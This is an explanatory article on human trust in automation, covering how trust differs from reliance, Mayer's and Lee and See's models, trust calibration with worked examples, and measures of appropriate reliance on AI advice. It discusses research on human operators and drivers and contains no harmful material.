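# Trust calibration in automated systems, and estimating trust from non-verbal behaviour

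## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work for them, such as an autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant, a program that reads X-ray images or a car that steers itself. Psychologists and engineers study it because people often leave faulty machines running or switch off good ones. From the 1970s on, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, date the first study centred on the subject to 1987, when Muir proposed a model of how people's trust in decision aids changes. The model was meant to help people rely on such aids to the right degree. Later researchers took much of their theory from work on trust between colleagues,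 which has caused some problems.

SAE International, an engineering society, maintains a scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, for example to keep to its lane and hold its distance from the lorry in front on a motorway, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road under limited conditions, and the driver may do something else as long as she takes over when the car signals her to.

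A driver's trust is her attitude to the system, such as thinking or feeling that it will get her round the next bend. Reliance and compliance are behaviours. She relies on the system if she lets the car take the bend without correcting it, and complies with it if she brakes when a collision warning sounds. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe reliance as passive and compliance as active. A person relies by leaving the system alone while it raises no alert, and complies by following its advice or responding to its alarm. The difference affects how cautiously people act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its usual definition of trust, cites work by Meyer on this. People were more cautious with systems that announce a hazard than with systems that signal normal operation and fall silent when something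 is wrong.

Trustworthiness is how well the car keeps its lane on a given road in given weather. It is a property of the car and can change while the driver's attitude stays the same, as may happen on a stretch of worn lane markings. Researchers speak of overtrust when the driver's trust exceeds the car's trustworthiness and of undertrust when it falls short. The literature uses the word "trustworthiness" loosely. Wong and colleagues complain that computer scientists assess *actual* trustworthiness, through a system's performance and governance, while human-factors researchers study *perceived* trustworthiness, which is how good the system seems to its users, and that the two groups seldom compare their results. Perceived trustworthiness is the driver's belief and can be wrong, so "trustworthiness" alone refers here to the car's actual trustworthiness.

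### Why uncertainty and vulnerability are in the definition

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine.

Trust requires both uncertainty and something at stake. If the driver could work out exactly what the car would do at every bend, she would not need to trust it. Nor would she need to if the car stood on rollers in a workshop, where a steering error harms nobody, though she might still have an opinion of the steering. Kohn and colleagues say that certainty and control replace trust when either condition is missing. Lee and See add a reason why the conditions are so often present: modern automation is too complex for its users to understand completely, and trust guides them where their understanding is incomplete.

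Researchers studying trust have to give participants something to lose, because a participant who loses nothing by a wrong decision may be reporting little more than an opinion of the software. Kohn and colleagues list examples such as simulated pasteurisation plants with a bonus for good performance, convoy routes under threat of a simulated attack, and a staged escape from a burning building with a robot as guide.

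Calling trust an attitude also separates it from reliance. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to act, or as the state of being exposed to someone else's actions. Lee and See organise these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. If trust were the act of relying, everything else that affects the act, such as workload or the operator's confidence in her own skill, would count as trust too, and no one could ask how much trust contributes to reliance.

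### Mayer's model, and its translation for machines

The most influential model of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) developed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ..." when it expects the other to do something that matters, whether or not it can monitor or control them.

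Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, notice the same difference between the two literatures. They suspect that automation researchers took "attitude" from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape use. The two definitions are closer than they look, because Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from acting on it, and at one point call trust an attitude. In their account, trust carries no risk until a person acts on it.

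Mayer and colleagues' model starts from three qualities that the trusting person perceives in the other. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is goodwill towards the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. If a mentor has great ability and integrity but no attachment to the employee, the employee would be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A well-meaning mentor without ability may damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people the wrong things. A shortage of any one of the three qualities can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues do not specify how low each can go before it does.

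To these they add *propensity*, a stable readiness to trust others, which differs between people and counts most before there is any information about the person in question. Perceptions and propensity together produce trust. Whether trust leads to action then depends on *perceived risk*, a term they use narrowly. It covers the chances of gain and loss in the situation, leaving out whatever the person thinks of the one she might trust. For the driver it would include heavy rain, high speed and a child on the back seat. The rule for action is a comparison:

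$$\text{take the risk if}\quad \text{trust} > \text{perceived risk}$$

Mayer and colleagues call the resulting act "risk-taking in relationship". Its outcome, good or bad, then changes the perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity that inform the next decision. They offer no common unit for trust and risk, so the inequality predicts which way behaviour should move when either changes, but not the point at which it will switch.

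Lee and Moray found a different comparison among operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when it did not. Both comparisons can apply at once. A driver in the rain can ask whether she trusts the car enough for these conditions and also whether she would drive any better herself. A change in either answer can lead her to take or release the wheel, even if her trust in the car stays the same.

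Under the model, neither predictability nor risk-taking is enough for trust. Employees can predict that a manager will punish whoever brings bad news, but they don't trust him enough to bring it. A farmer who plants before the rains takes a risk, but the weather is not a party to whom he can make himself vulnerable. The farmer's case matters for automation because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition". A lane-keeping system seems more like a colleague than rain does, but how much more is debatable.

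Lee and See made the model usable for machines by replacing its three perceptions with three kinds of information about a system, which Lee and Moray had identified earlier:

- *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record of reliability, and takes the place of ability. The driver has watched the car hold its lane for six months.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and takes the place of integrity. She knows that cameras read the lane markings, and so can foresee trouble in snow that she has never driven through.
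- *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended, and takes the place of benevolence. She has read that the system is for motorways.

Ability corresponds closely to performance. Integrity corresponds more loosely to process, since an algorithm can suit a bend in the road without keeping a promise. Benevolence and purpose are the weakest match because, as Lee and See explain, automation has no intentions of its own and at best embodies those of its designers, while loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. Benevolence also excludes help given for profit, which makes it hard to apply to a product that someone sells. The comparison is still useful because a driver can have good information of one kind and none of another. Her trust also depends on the task, and a car's long good record on motorways gives her little reason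 to trust it in a city centre. Mayer and colleagues likewise argue that asking whether you trust someone is incomplete without specifying what you trust them to do.

### Cases where attitude and act come apart

Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may rely on automation because they lack the mental resources to do otherwise, and that people with too little training may rely on a system they distrust. For example, a control room operator might dislike an automatic controller that has failed before, but leave it running because she is dealing with four alarms and has no attention to spare. She relies on it even though neither the controller nor her opinion of it has improved. A researcher who had only the log of her actions would mistake this reliance for trust.

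It is just as easy to mistake a lack of reliance for distrust. A driver may trust her car's automated steering but switch it off on a mountain road because she enjoys driving. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also intervene out of curiosity, knowingly accepting worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves. Someone who measured trust by minutes of manual control would classify all of these people as distrustful.

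A passenger may board a driverless shuttle because it is the last one home. Mayer and colleagues accept that people can cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. Their other examples of such cooperation involve little risk, as when an employee works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The shuttle passenger, however, is fully exposed. She is vulnerable but lacks the willingness to be vulnerable that trust also requires. Observers can't infer her attitude from her presence on board, since she would have boarded however little she trusted the shuttle, unless she was terrified of it.

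A driver can be in a similar position to the employee with the powerful manager. If an alarm sounds whenever she looks away from the road, she will keep her eyes on it however much she trusts the automated steering.

The mistake in all of these cases is to infer an attitude from an act. An act is evidence about trust only to the extent that the person would have acted differently if she had trusted the system more or less. A free choice between two workable options, with time to decide and something at stake, comes close to meeting that condition, while riding a shuttle because there is no alternative does not meet it at all. Most real use of automation falls somewhere between, so an observer has to work out how far a situation meets the condition before drawing conclusions about trust from what people do.

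### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers and sociologists think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines, and that people can only rely on them. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) set out the case at length in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* In this dispute, "reliance" means a considered expectation that something will work, not the behaviour of leaving a system in control.

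Wacquez and colleagues describe trust between people as a mutual engagement in which each party takes on obligations and can make claims on the other. It would be absurd to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve. They also hold that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes betrayal from disappointment, and a robot that malfunctions or falls short of its advertising can only disappoint. They take a further condition from Lars Hertzberg, who argues that trusting someone means submitting to that person's judgement. When he only relies on someone, he writes, "I remain the judge of his actions." If these are the conditions of trust, human dealings with robots meet none of them, and a sociologist could conclude that roboticists have been studying something other than trust.

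Roboticists answer that trust need not be mutual. Mayer's model is explicitly one-directional, so it should not matter whether the robot can trust anyone back. Lee and See reply instead that people attribute motives to machines, and do so more as machines take on human features such as speech. However, this does not show that machines have motives.

Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that bears on this dispute. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. One group believed an automatic controller would take over and the other believed a second operator would, but the same controller did the work in both conditions. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined. People who believed their partner was human delegated more when they thought they themselves appeared less trustworthy, an effect that was absent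 in those who believed it was a machine. Trust was also more closely tied to the decision to delegate when the supposed partner was a machine. So the sociologists seem to be right that mutual regard plays a part between people and is missing with machines. Trust in a machine still rises and falls with performance and is still associated with delegation, and this is the attitude automation researchers want to measure.

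Hertzberg's condition is harder to accept, even for trust between people. He holds that if I trust someone, there cannot be respects in which I distrust him. Mayer and colleagues think nearly the opposite, since a person may trust an analyst with figures but not with customers. By Hertzberg's standard, much ordinary trust between colleagues would also count as reliance rather than trust. A Level 2 driver, moreover, ought not to have the attitude he describes, because her role is to keep judging what the car does.

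The better objection concerns betrayal. A steering system cannot exploit its driver, but a company that overstates what the system can do might. Wacquez and colleagues point out that institutions design, build and deploy robots, and that people may or may not trust those institutions, a subject robotics research has barely addressed. Some of what a driver reports as trust in her car may be trust in its maker. As a compromise, Wacquez and colleagues treat trust as a practical, unreflective way of engaging with the world, including robots. This allows for trust in machines, but unreflective engagement looks a good deal like what Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist on whom both they and Mayer and colleagues draw, called *confidence*. He reserved that word for a person who does not consider alternatives, such as someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon, and kept *trust* for a person who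 sees the risk and accepts it.

Researchers can still measure the attitude that Lee and See defined, but they have reason to be careful with questions taken from research on people. Ullman and Malle designed a questionnaire for trust in robots, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, that lets respondents decline any item that does not apply to the machine they are rating. This seems the right way to handle a question such as whether a lane-keeping system is sincere.

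### Inferring what nobody can observe

Trust is a latent variable, meaning that researchers cannot measure it directly and must infer it from things it is thought to influence. Kohn and colleagues searched the automation literature for ways to measure trust and identified sixteen kinds of self-report, nine behavioural measures and four physiological measures. They then assigned the measures to the parts of Mayer's model.

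| Family | What researchers record | Part of Mayer's model, according to Kohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Ratings of the system, of one's trust in it, or of one's general tendency to trust machines | Perceived trustworthiness, trust or propensity, depending on the questions |
| Choices | Delegating, relying, complying, intervening, verifying | Risk-taking in relationship |
| Bodily signals | Gaze, skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity | Trust; for skin and heart also perceived risk; for brain activity also perceived trustworthiness |

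Questionnaires are the only type of measure that covers propensity to trust, and the only one in which people state their attitude. Mayer and colleagues thought trust itself called for a survey or a similar method, because trust is a willingness, which differs from any observable act. Besides the weaknesses of particular scales, a drawback of questionnaires is that someone usually has to interrupt the task to ask. Many questionnaires also mix Mayer's components. For example, a form that reports one total for "the system is reliable" and "I trust the system" combines a belief with an attitude.

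Choices are easy to record in most experiments, because people must delegate, intervene or check in order to do the task. Li and colleagues give the common principle that people who trust a system follow its advice more, depend on it more, hand it more decisions and oversee it less. But these choices record risk-taking, which depends on both trust and perceived risk. Kohn and colleagues describe inferring trust from behaviour as an inverse problem, in which causes must be recovered from their effects, and they recommend pairing every behavioural measure with a more direct one, such as a questionnaire. Whether a fast or slow response counts as trust also depends on the task. Taking a system's advice quickly probably reflects trust, so a short decision time is counted as a sign of it. A slow reaction to an event that needs attention is also counted as a sign of trust, because the person may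 have been relying on the system too much, though the evidence for this is mixed.

Bodily signals attract researchers because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the person. In Kohn and colleagues' classification, they are the only family of measures besides questionnaires that can measure trust itself, but this part of the classification needs the most caution. The reviewers made most of the assignments by their own judgement, following a measure's creators where they had said what they meant to capture. An entry in the table is therefore a claim about what a signal should reflect, and its inclusion does not mean that an experiment supports it.

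Gaze is hard to classify. Kohn and colleagues list verification, or checking on a system, as a behaviour and assign it to risk-taking. They list eye tracking as a physiological measure and assign it to trust, yet they also describe it as in effect an expression of monitoring or verification. A driver's glance at the road to check that the car is keeping its lane should be classified the same way whether a button press or a camera records it. Mayer and colleagues had already given monitoring as an example of a *lack* of risk-taking in the relationship, which places it under risk-taking rather than trust. On that reading, a glance is a choice that factors other than trust can influence, including the driver's assigned role. A long look at a phone is a lapse in her duty at Level 2 and may be a sign of overtrust, but at Level 3 it may only mean that she has understood the rules.

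Skin and heart signals are ambiguous because the table lists both as indicators of trust and perceived risk together, which Mayer's rule for action weighs against each other. If a driver's skin conductance jumps when a lorry cuts in, she may have lost trust in the car, or she may trust it as much as before and be frightened of the lorry.

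## What it means for trust to be calibrated

A driver's trust in her car is well calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the car is. Even with a perfect measure of her trust, a researcher also has to know how well the car drives to tell whether she trusts it too much.

Lee and See add two properties, because trust can be right overall and still be a poor guide to what to do next. *Resolution* is how strongly trust changes when the system's trustworthiness changes. If a driver's trust barely drops on worn lane markings, where the car steers far worse, it has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may trust the lane-keeping but doubt the emergency braking, while another driver trusts the car as a whole. Trust with high temporal specificity follows the car's abilities from minute to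 minute. Without it, a driver may trust the car a little less after a bad winter but no less when she drives into a fog bank. Fog comes and goes within hours, so trust that lacks temporal specificity can't have much resolution there.

### Day and fog

Suppose a program identifies ships from a harbour camera. It is right 99% of the time by day and 70% of the time in fog, and half the ships arrive in each condition. An operator working alone is right 90% of the time in both. She knows her own accuracy and rates her trust in the program as a percentage. For each ship, she relies on the program if that percentage is above 90 and otherwise identifies the ship herself.

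| Trust by day | Trust in fog | What she does | Ships identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 84.5% | Identifies every ship herself | 90% |
| 91% | 91% | Leaves every ship to the program | 84.5% |
| 85% | 56% | Identifies every ship herself | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | Relies on the program by day only | 94.5% |
| 99% | 70% | Relies on the program by day only | 94.5% |

The program's average accuracy is 84.5%, so an operator who trusts it at 84.5% in all weather is perfectly calibrated on average. But her trust has no resolution, and she gets no benefit from a program that is nearly faultless half the time. If a manager persuaded her to raise her trust by 6.5 points, her results would get worse, because she would then rely on the program in fog as well and be right 84.5% of the time.

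Resolution alone doesn't help her either. In the third row, her trust drops by 29 points in fog, as much as the program's accuracy does, but it is 14 points too low throughout, so she never relies on the program. In the fourth row, her trust is 15 points too high in fog, but this does no harm because 85% is still below her own 90%. Errors in trust affect her results only when her trust and the program's accuracy fall on opposite sides of 90%.

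*Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the resulting failures their usual names, *misuse* and *disuse*. As Lee and See summarise them, people misuse automation when they inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on it inappropriately, and disuse it when they reject what it can do. The operator who leaves every ship to the program misuses it in fog, while the one who identifies every ship herself disuses it by day. Overtrust and undertrust are the corresponding errors of attitude. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) links attitude to use by saying that calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities exactly and that the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects it. Calibrated trust may prevent misuse and disuse, but their absence doesn't show that trust is calibrated. The operator in the fourth row neither misuses nor disuses the program, yet her trust is wrong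 in both conditions.

How serious overtrust and undertrust are depends on the system. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that overtrust is the serious danger in cars that need a supervising driver. In a driverless taxi, where passengers never have to take over, they see the main risk as a milder one, that people won't use it. They also point out that a driver's trust may be well calibrated for some situations and poorly calibrated for others, particularly unfamiliar ones.

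*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants behaved much like the operator who relies on automation whatever the conditions. They flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time before a thunderstorm began and 50% of the time afterwards. Participants' own inspections were right about 81% of the time before the storm and 86% during it. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout, but the 28 participants who received no other warning increased their manual inspections only from 15% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy fell from 86% to 60%.

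They would presumably have kept their accuracy between 80% and 90% if they had inspected every picture by hand during the storm. This is a guess, because the 86% comes only from the pictures that people in all groups chose to inspect that way. The participants also had a time limit, and the researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10. Some participants may have accepted lower accuracy to save time, and whether that was a mistake depends on the consequences of an error.

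### When relying is worth it

Let $p_S$ be the probability that the system is right in the present conditions and $p_H$ the probability that the person would be right. A system error costs $L_S$ and a human error costs $L_H$. Relying may also require some checking, at a cost $c$ per case. The expected loss from relying is the chance of a system error times its cost, plus the cost of checking. The expected loss from doing the task oneself is the chance of a human error times its cost. So a person who wants to lose as little as possible should rely when

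$$(1-p_S)\,L_S + c \;<\; (1-p_H)\,L_H$$

Solving for the system's accuracy gives the threshold it has to clear:

$$p_S \;>\; 1-\frac{(1-p_H)\,L_H - c}{L_S}$$

In the harbour example, if all errors are equally bad and the operator does no checking, the threshold for relying on the program is 90%, her own accuracy. If checking is a fiftieth as bad for her as an error, the threshold rises to 92%. If it is more than nine hundredths as bad, she should identify ships herself even by day, because in daylight the program makes only nine fewer errors per hundred ships than she does.

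The threshold moves much further when the program's errors and hers are not equally serious. The program might mistake a tanker for a fishing boat, for example, where she would only confuse two tankers. If its errors are three times as serious as hers, it must be right 96.7% of the time before she should rely on it. If they are more than ten times as serious, 99% is not enough. If her errors are four times as serious as the program's, the threshold drops to 60% and she should rely on it in fog as well. Trust of 85%, which was rightly too low to act on before, would then be more than enough.

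Checking can also catch errors, in which case $1-p_S$ should be the error rate that remains after checking. A check that caught four in five of the program's mistakes in fog would cut its error rate there from 30% to 6%. Relying on the program would then be the better choice, provided the effort of each check counted for less than 0.04 of an error. Supervised driving depends on this kind of trade-off. Because people can rely on a system while checking it, reliance comes in degrees. Lee and See treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging the automation, but admit that this is a simplification, since real automation often has many modes.

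In practice, the operator doesn't know these probabilities, so she uses her trust in place of $p_S$ and her self-confidence in place of $p_H$. Either can be wrong.

### Measuring how well people rely

The operator commits herself before she sees the program's answer, but many AI tools give their answer as advice, which the person can take or reject. The obvious measure of these decisions is how often the person follows correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found about ten that took this approach.

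Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such a count gives people credit for following advice when they had the same answer already. They ask participants to answer first, then show the advice, then let them revise. Only the cases in which the advice contradicts the first answer count, and these yield two proportions:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

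$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 200 scans shows a tumour, then sees a program's advice and can change her answer. On 160 scans they agree, and she keeps her answer. Both are right on 150 of these and wrong on 10. On 25 scans she is initially wrong and the program is right, and she switches to its answer on 15 of them. On the last 15 scans she is initially right and the program is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 12. Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

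The simple count gives a different result. She ends up with the program's answer on 165 of the 175 scans where it is right. That rate of 94% looks excellent, but she needed no advice on 150 of those scans. She rejects the program's answer on only 12 of the 25 scans where it is wrong. This looks poor, but on 10 of those 25 she had made the same mistake herself, so the program did not mislead her.

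She would have been right on 165 scans alone and the program on 175, but together they are right on 177. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for this outcome, in which the person with advice does better than either the person or the program alone. The participants in their own experiment did not meet this demanding standard.

In that experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. The researchers chose the reviews so that the program was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and kept their own correct answers 71.87% of the time. When the program highlighted the words behind its verdict, they switched 38.87% of the time and kept their correct answers 69.45% of the time. The rise in switching was borderline statistically significant, and the small fall in keeping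 correct answers could easily be due to chance.

Participants who rated the program as more trustworthy switched to correct advice more often, but also gave up more of their own correct answers. This is the pattern one would expect from trust without resolution, which makes people follow good and bad advice alike. Both effects were small, however, and participants gave their ratings after the task, so their behaviour may have affected the ratings.

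In the two-step procedure, someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the rate of switching. A radiologist who sees the program's verdict together with the scan may behave differently. Researchers also have not agreed on terminology. About ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these two proportions, and two more follow a scheme that focuses on how far technology dominates its users. When someone abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while the term in the dominance scheme is "beneficial over-reliance".

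### The wrong rate, or the wrong cases

Studies of advice often find that people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet the same studies find that most mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this apparent contradiction to a definition that confuses relying at the wrong rate with relying in the wrong cases.

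Their method compares four scores. The baseline $R_0$ is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark $R$ is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing between her own answer and the AI's in each case, using all the information on view. $B$ is what the real person scores. The fourth score, $R^m$, is what the ideal decision-maker would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but could choose the cases. Dividing by the available improvement, $R - R_0$, gives two losses:

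$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0}\qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Guo and colleagues measure how often a person follows the AI using only the cases where her own answer differs from its advice. Their split between reliance loss and discrimination loss can also be applied to the harbour, where the operator hands whole cases to the program. The baseline is 90%, from never relying on the program, and the benchmark is 94.5%, from relying on it for half of the ships, all of them by day. An operator who also relies on it for half of the ships, but chooses them by coin toss, scores 87.25%. She relies on the program at the ideal rate, so her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is her 7.25-point shortfall from the benchmark divided by the 4.5-point gap between benchmark and baseline, or about 1.6. Because she scores below the baseline, she would do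 better without the program.

An operator who never relies has the opposite profile, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. If her trust is the same in all weathers, raising it would not help, because she would then always rely and her reliance loss would rise to 2.2. The defect in her trust in this case is a lack of resolution, which the split does not identify because it only locates the loss in her behaviour.

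Applying the method to earlier experiments changes some of their conclusions. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and found that adding explanations brought no improvement. They suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but calculate that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker, choosing when to rely on the AI and when on the participants, would have done barely better than by always following the AI.

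The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written questions. The main analyses let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same data used to score it, which inflates the benchmark and so tends to exaggerate how badly real people discriminate. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate and report that their conclusions held.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there is no sign that explanations made them better at spotting errors. When most of the advice is good, a general increase in following it will raise the overall score.

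### Whether a questionnaire can show how much trust is enough

All of these measures need a record of decisions and the correct answers. A questionnaire would require far less work, if its scores could show whether trust is too low, too high or about right. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes score ranges for this purpose for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, on which people rate nine statements from 1 to 5. An average of 2.30 or less would indicate undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or more overtrust.

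The numbers come from two sets of online surveys. In one, 711 people watched a short video about police use of facial recognition, and in the other, 227 people watched one about facial recognition payments. Everyone then filled in the scale and picked a description of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues matched the scores to the descriptions, then set the limits by assuming that people with the lowest scores trust too little and people with the highest may trust too much.

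Nobody measured how well the systems recognise faces. The limits would be the same for a system that never errs and one that guesses, so a person who gives an excellent system an average of 3.7 counts as overtrusting it. Beltrão and colleagues borrowed the procedure from usability research, where it makes more sense, because users' reports that a program is awkward are good evidence that it is, while their complete trust in a program is much weaker evidence that they should trust it. They describe overtrust and undertrust as poor *resolution*, although a score taken once cannot show whether trust changes with the system.

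Another difficulty is that the scale's statements cover risk, goodwill and legal protection as well as competence. Someone who thinks face payment works perfectly but the law on it is feeble may score in the middle and pass as adequately trusting. Beltrão and colleagues call the ranges an aid to interpretation and ask for further research on whether "adequate" scores reflect appropriate trust. The ranges may be useful for noticing that a group of users has unusually strong feelings about a system. They can't show how much trust is enough, because that depends on the system, the task and the consequences of errors, and the scale doesn't measure any of these objectively.

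Ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether they were right to follow it.

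### The objection that there is no common scale

Defining calibration as a match between trust and reliability has a more basic problem. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 is neither higher nor lower than a reliability of 84.5%. If the two have no common scale, it is unclear what it would mean for them to be equal.

Walker and colleagues concede much of this. They write that calibration is in theory an objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability, but that in practice researchers assess it instead, by judging whether a driver's trust suits the situation. They think such assessments reveal more about why people use automation than a measurement would. They also warn that a single trust measurement can only be used to evaluate a system relative to another.

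The harbour example avoided the difficulty by assuming that the operator's trust was a percentage. A researcher can get a similar figure by asking the operator how many of the next hundred ships the program will identify correctly. Her answer can be compared directly with the program's record, but it is a belief about performance, which is narrower than the attitude Lee and See defined. Ratings are more useful for tracking changes in trust than for measuring its level. If the operator's rating falls from 6 by day to 3 in fog, her trust has moved in the right direction, which is some evidence of resolution, but we still don't know whether 3 is low enough.

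The best reply to the objection is to compare decisions instead of attitudes. If an operator identifies 90% of ships correctly and the best possible policy would identify 94.5%, she is 4.5 percentage points short, and both numbers are in the same unit. Guo and colleagues use only such units. Okamura and Yamada also avoid trust ratings, and their software infers overtrust from people's choices. They define overtrust as believing that a system is better at a task than oneself when it is actually worse, and they treat a person's decision to rely on the system as evidence of that belief.

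This reply works for reliance, but it does not show that calibrated trust can be measured. Suppose the operator correctly believes the program is right 70% of the time in fog, but has lost confidence in herself and thinks she is right only 60% of the time. She leaves the ships in fog to the program and loses 20 correct identifications in every hundred. Under Okamura and Yamada's definition, she is overtrusting. But her trust in the program is accurate, and her opinion of her own eyesight needs correcting. A researcher would have to ask her about both to find this out.

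The comparison also requires someone to know the right answers and how each party would have done alone. An experimenter can arrange this by showing everyone the same scans twice. But when a driver on a real road lets the car steer through a bend, there is no record of how well she would have done it herself.

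## How trust forms and becomes too high or too low

A driver may have some trust in a new car's automated steering before she first uses it, and six months later she has hundreds of trips to judge it by. In a 2015 review of experiments published between 2002 and 2013, Hoff and Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers, which matter at different stages of a person's experience with a system. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes these layers in detail.

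*Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is much like propensity in Mayer's model, and varies with age, gender, culture and personality. *Situational trust* depends on external circumstances, such as workload and risk, and internal ones, such as mood and self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the system. Some of it forms before she uses the system, from the maker's reputation or from similar products, and the rest forms as she sees what the system does.

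The driver's trust depends at first mostly on her disposition and what the dealer told her, and after six months mainly on how the car has steered. The situational layer doesn't fade in the same way. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) notes that it can change quickly, even for reasons unconnected with the system. A driver in a bad mood may trust the steering less tonight than she did yesterday, although the car steers just as well.

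What people hear about a system before using it can change their behaviour as well as their opinions. Körber and colleagues, whose work Jieun Lee summarises, gave drivers different introductions to an automated driving system. Drivers whose introduction encouraged trust relied on the system differently and paid less attention.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the evidence on learned trust comes from simulated pasteurisation plants. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had operators run a plant in which a pump sends raw milk to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85°C counts towards the operator's score, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk flows back to the start. The operator can set the pump's speed herself or leave it to an automatic controller, so researchers can tell from the log of each run how much she used the automation.

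Muir and Moray's experiment, which others later repeated, had only six participants, all male engineering students. The pump's flow and the display's reading were varied separately, and each could be correct, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong at random, which gave nine versions of the plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. They used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

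In the best-known result, trust in machines developed in the reverse of the order proposed for trust in close relationships. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed that people first find a partner's actions *predictable*, then come to see the partner as a *dependable* person, and finally have *faith* that the partner will be caring in situations that have not yet arisen. Muir adapted this theory to machines and expected trust to grow in the same order. She and Moray tested this by checking which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at each stage of an operator's experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. This is plausible, because a beginner has no record to go by and can only have a general expectation that the machine will work well.

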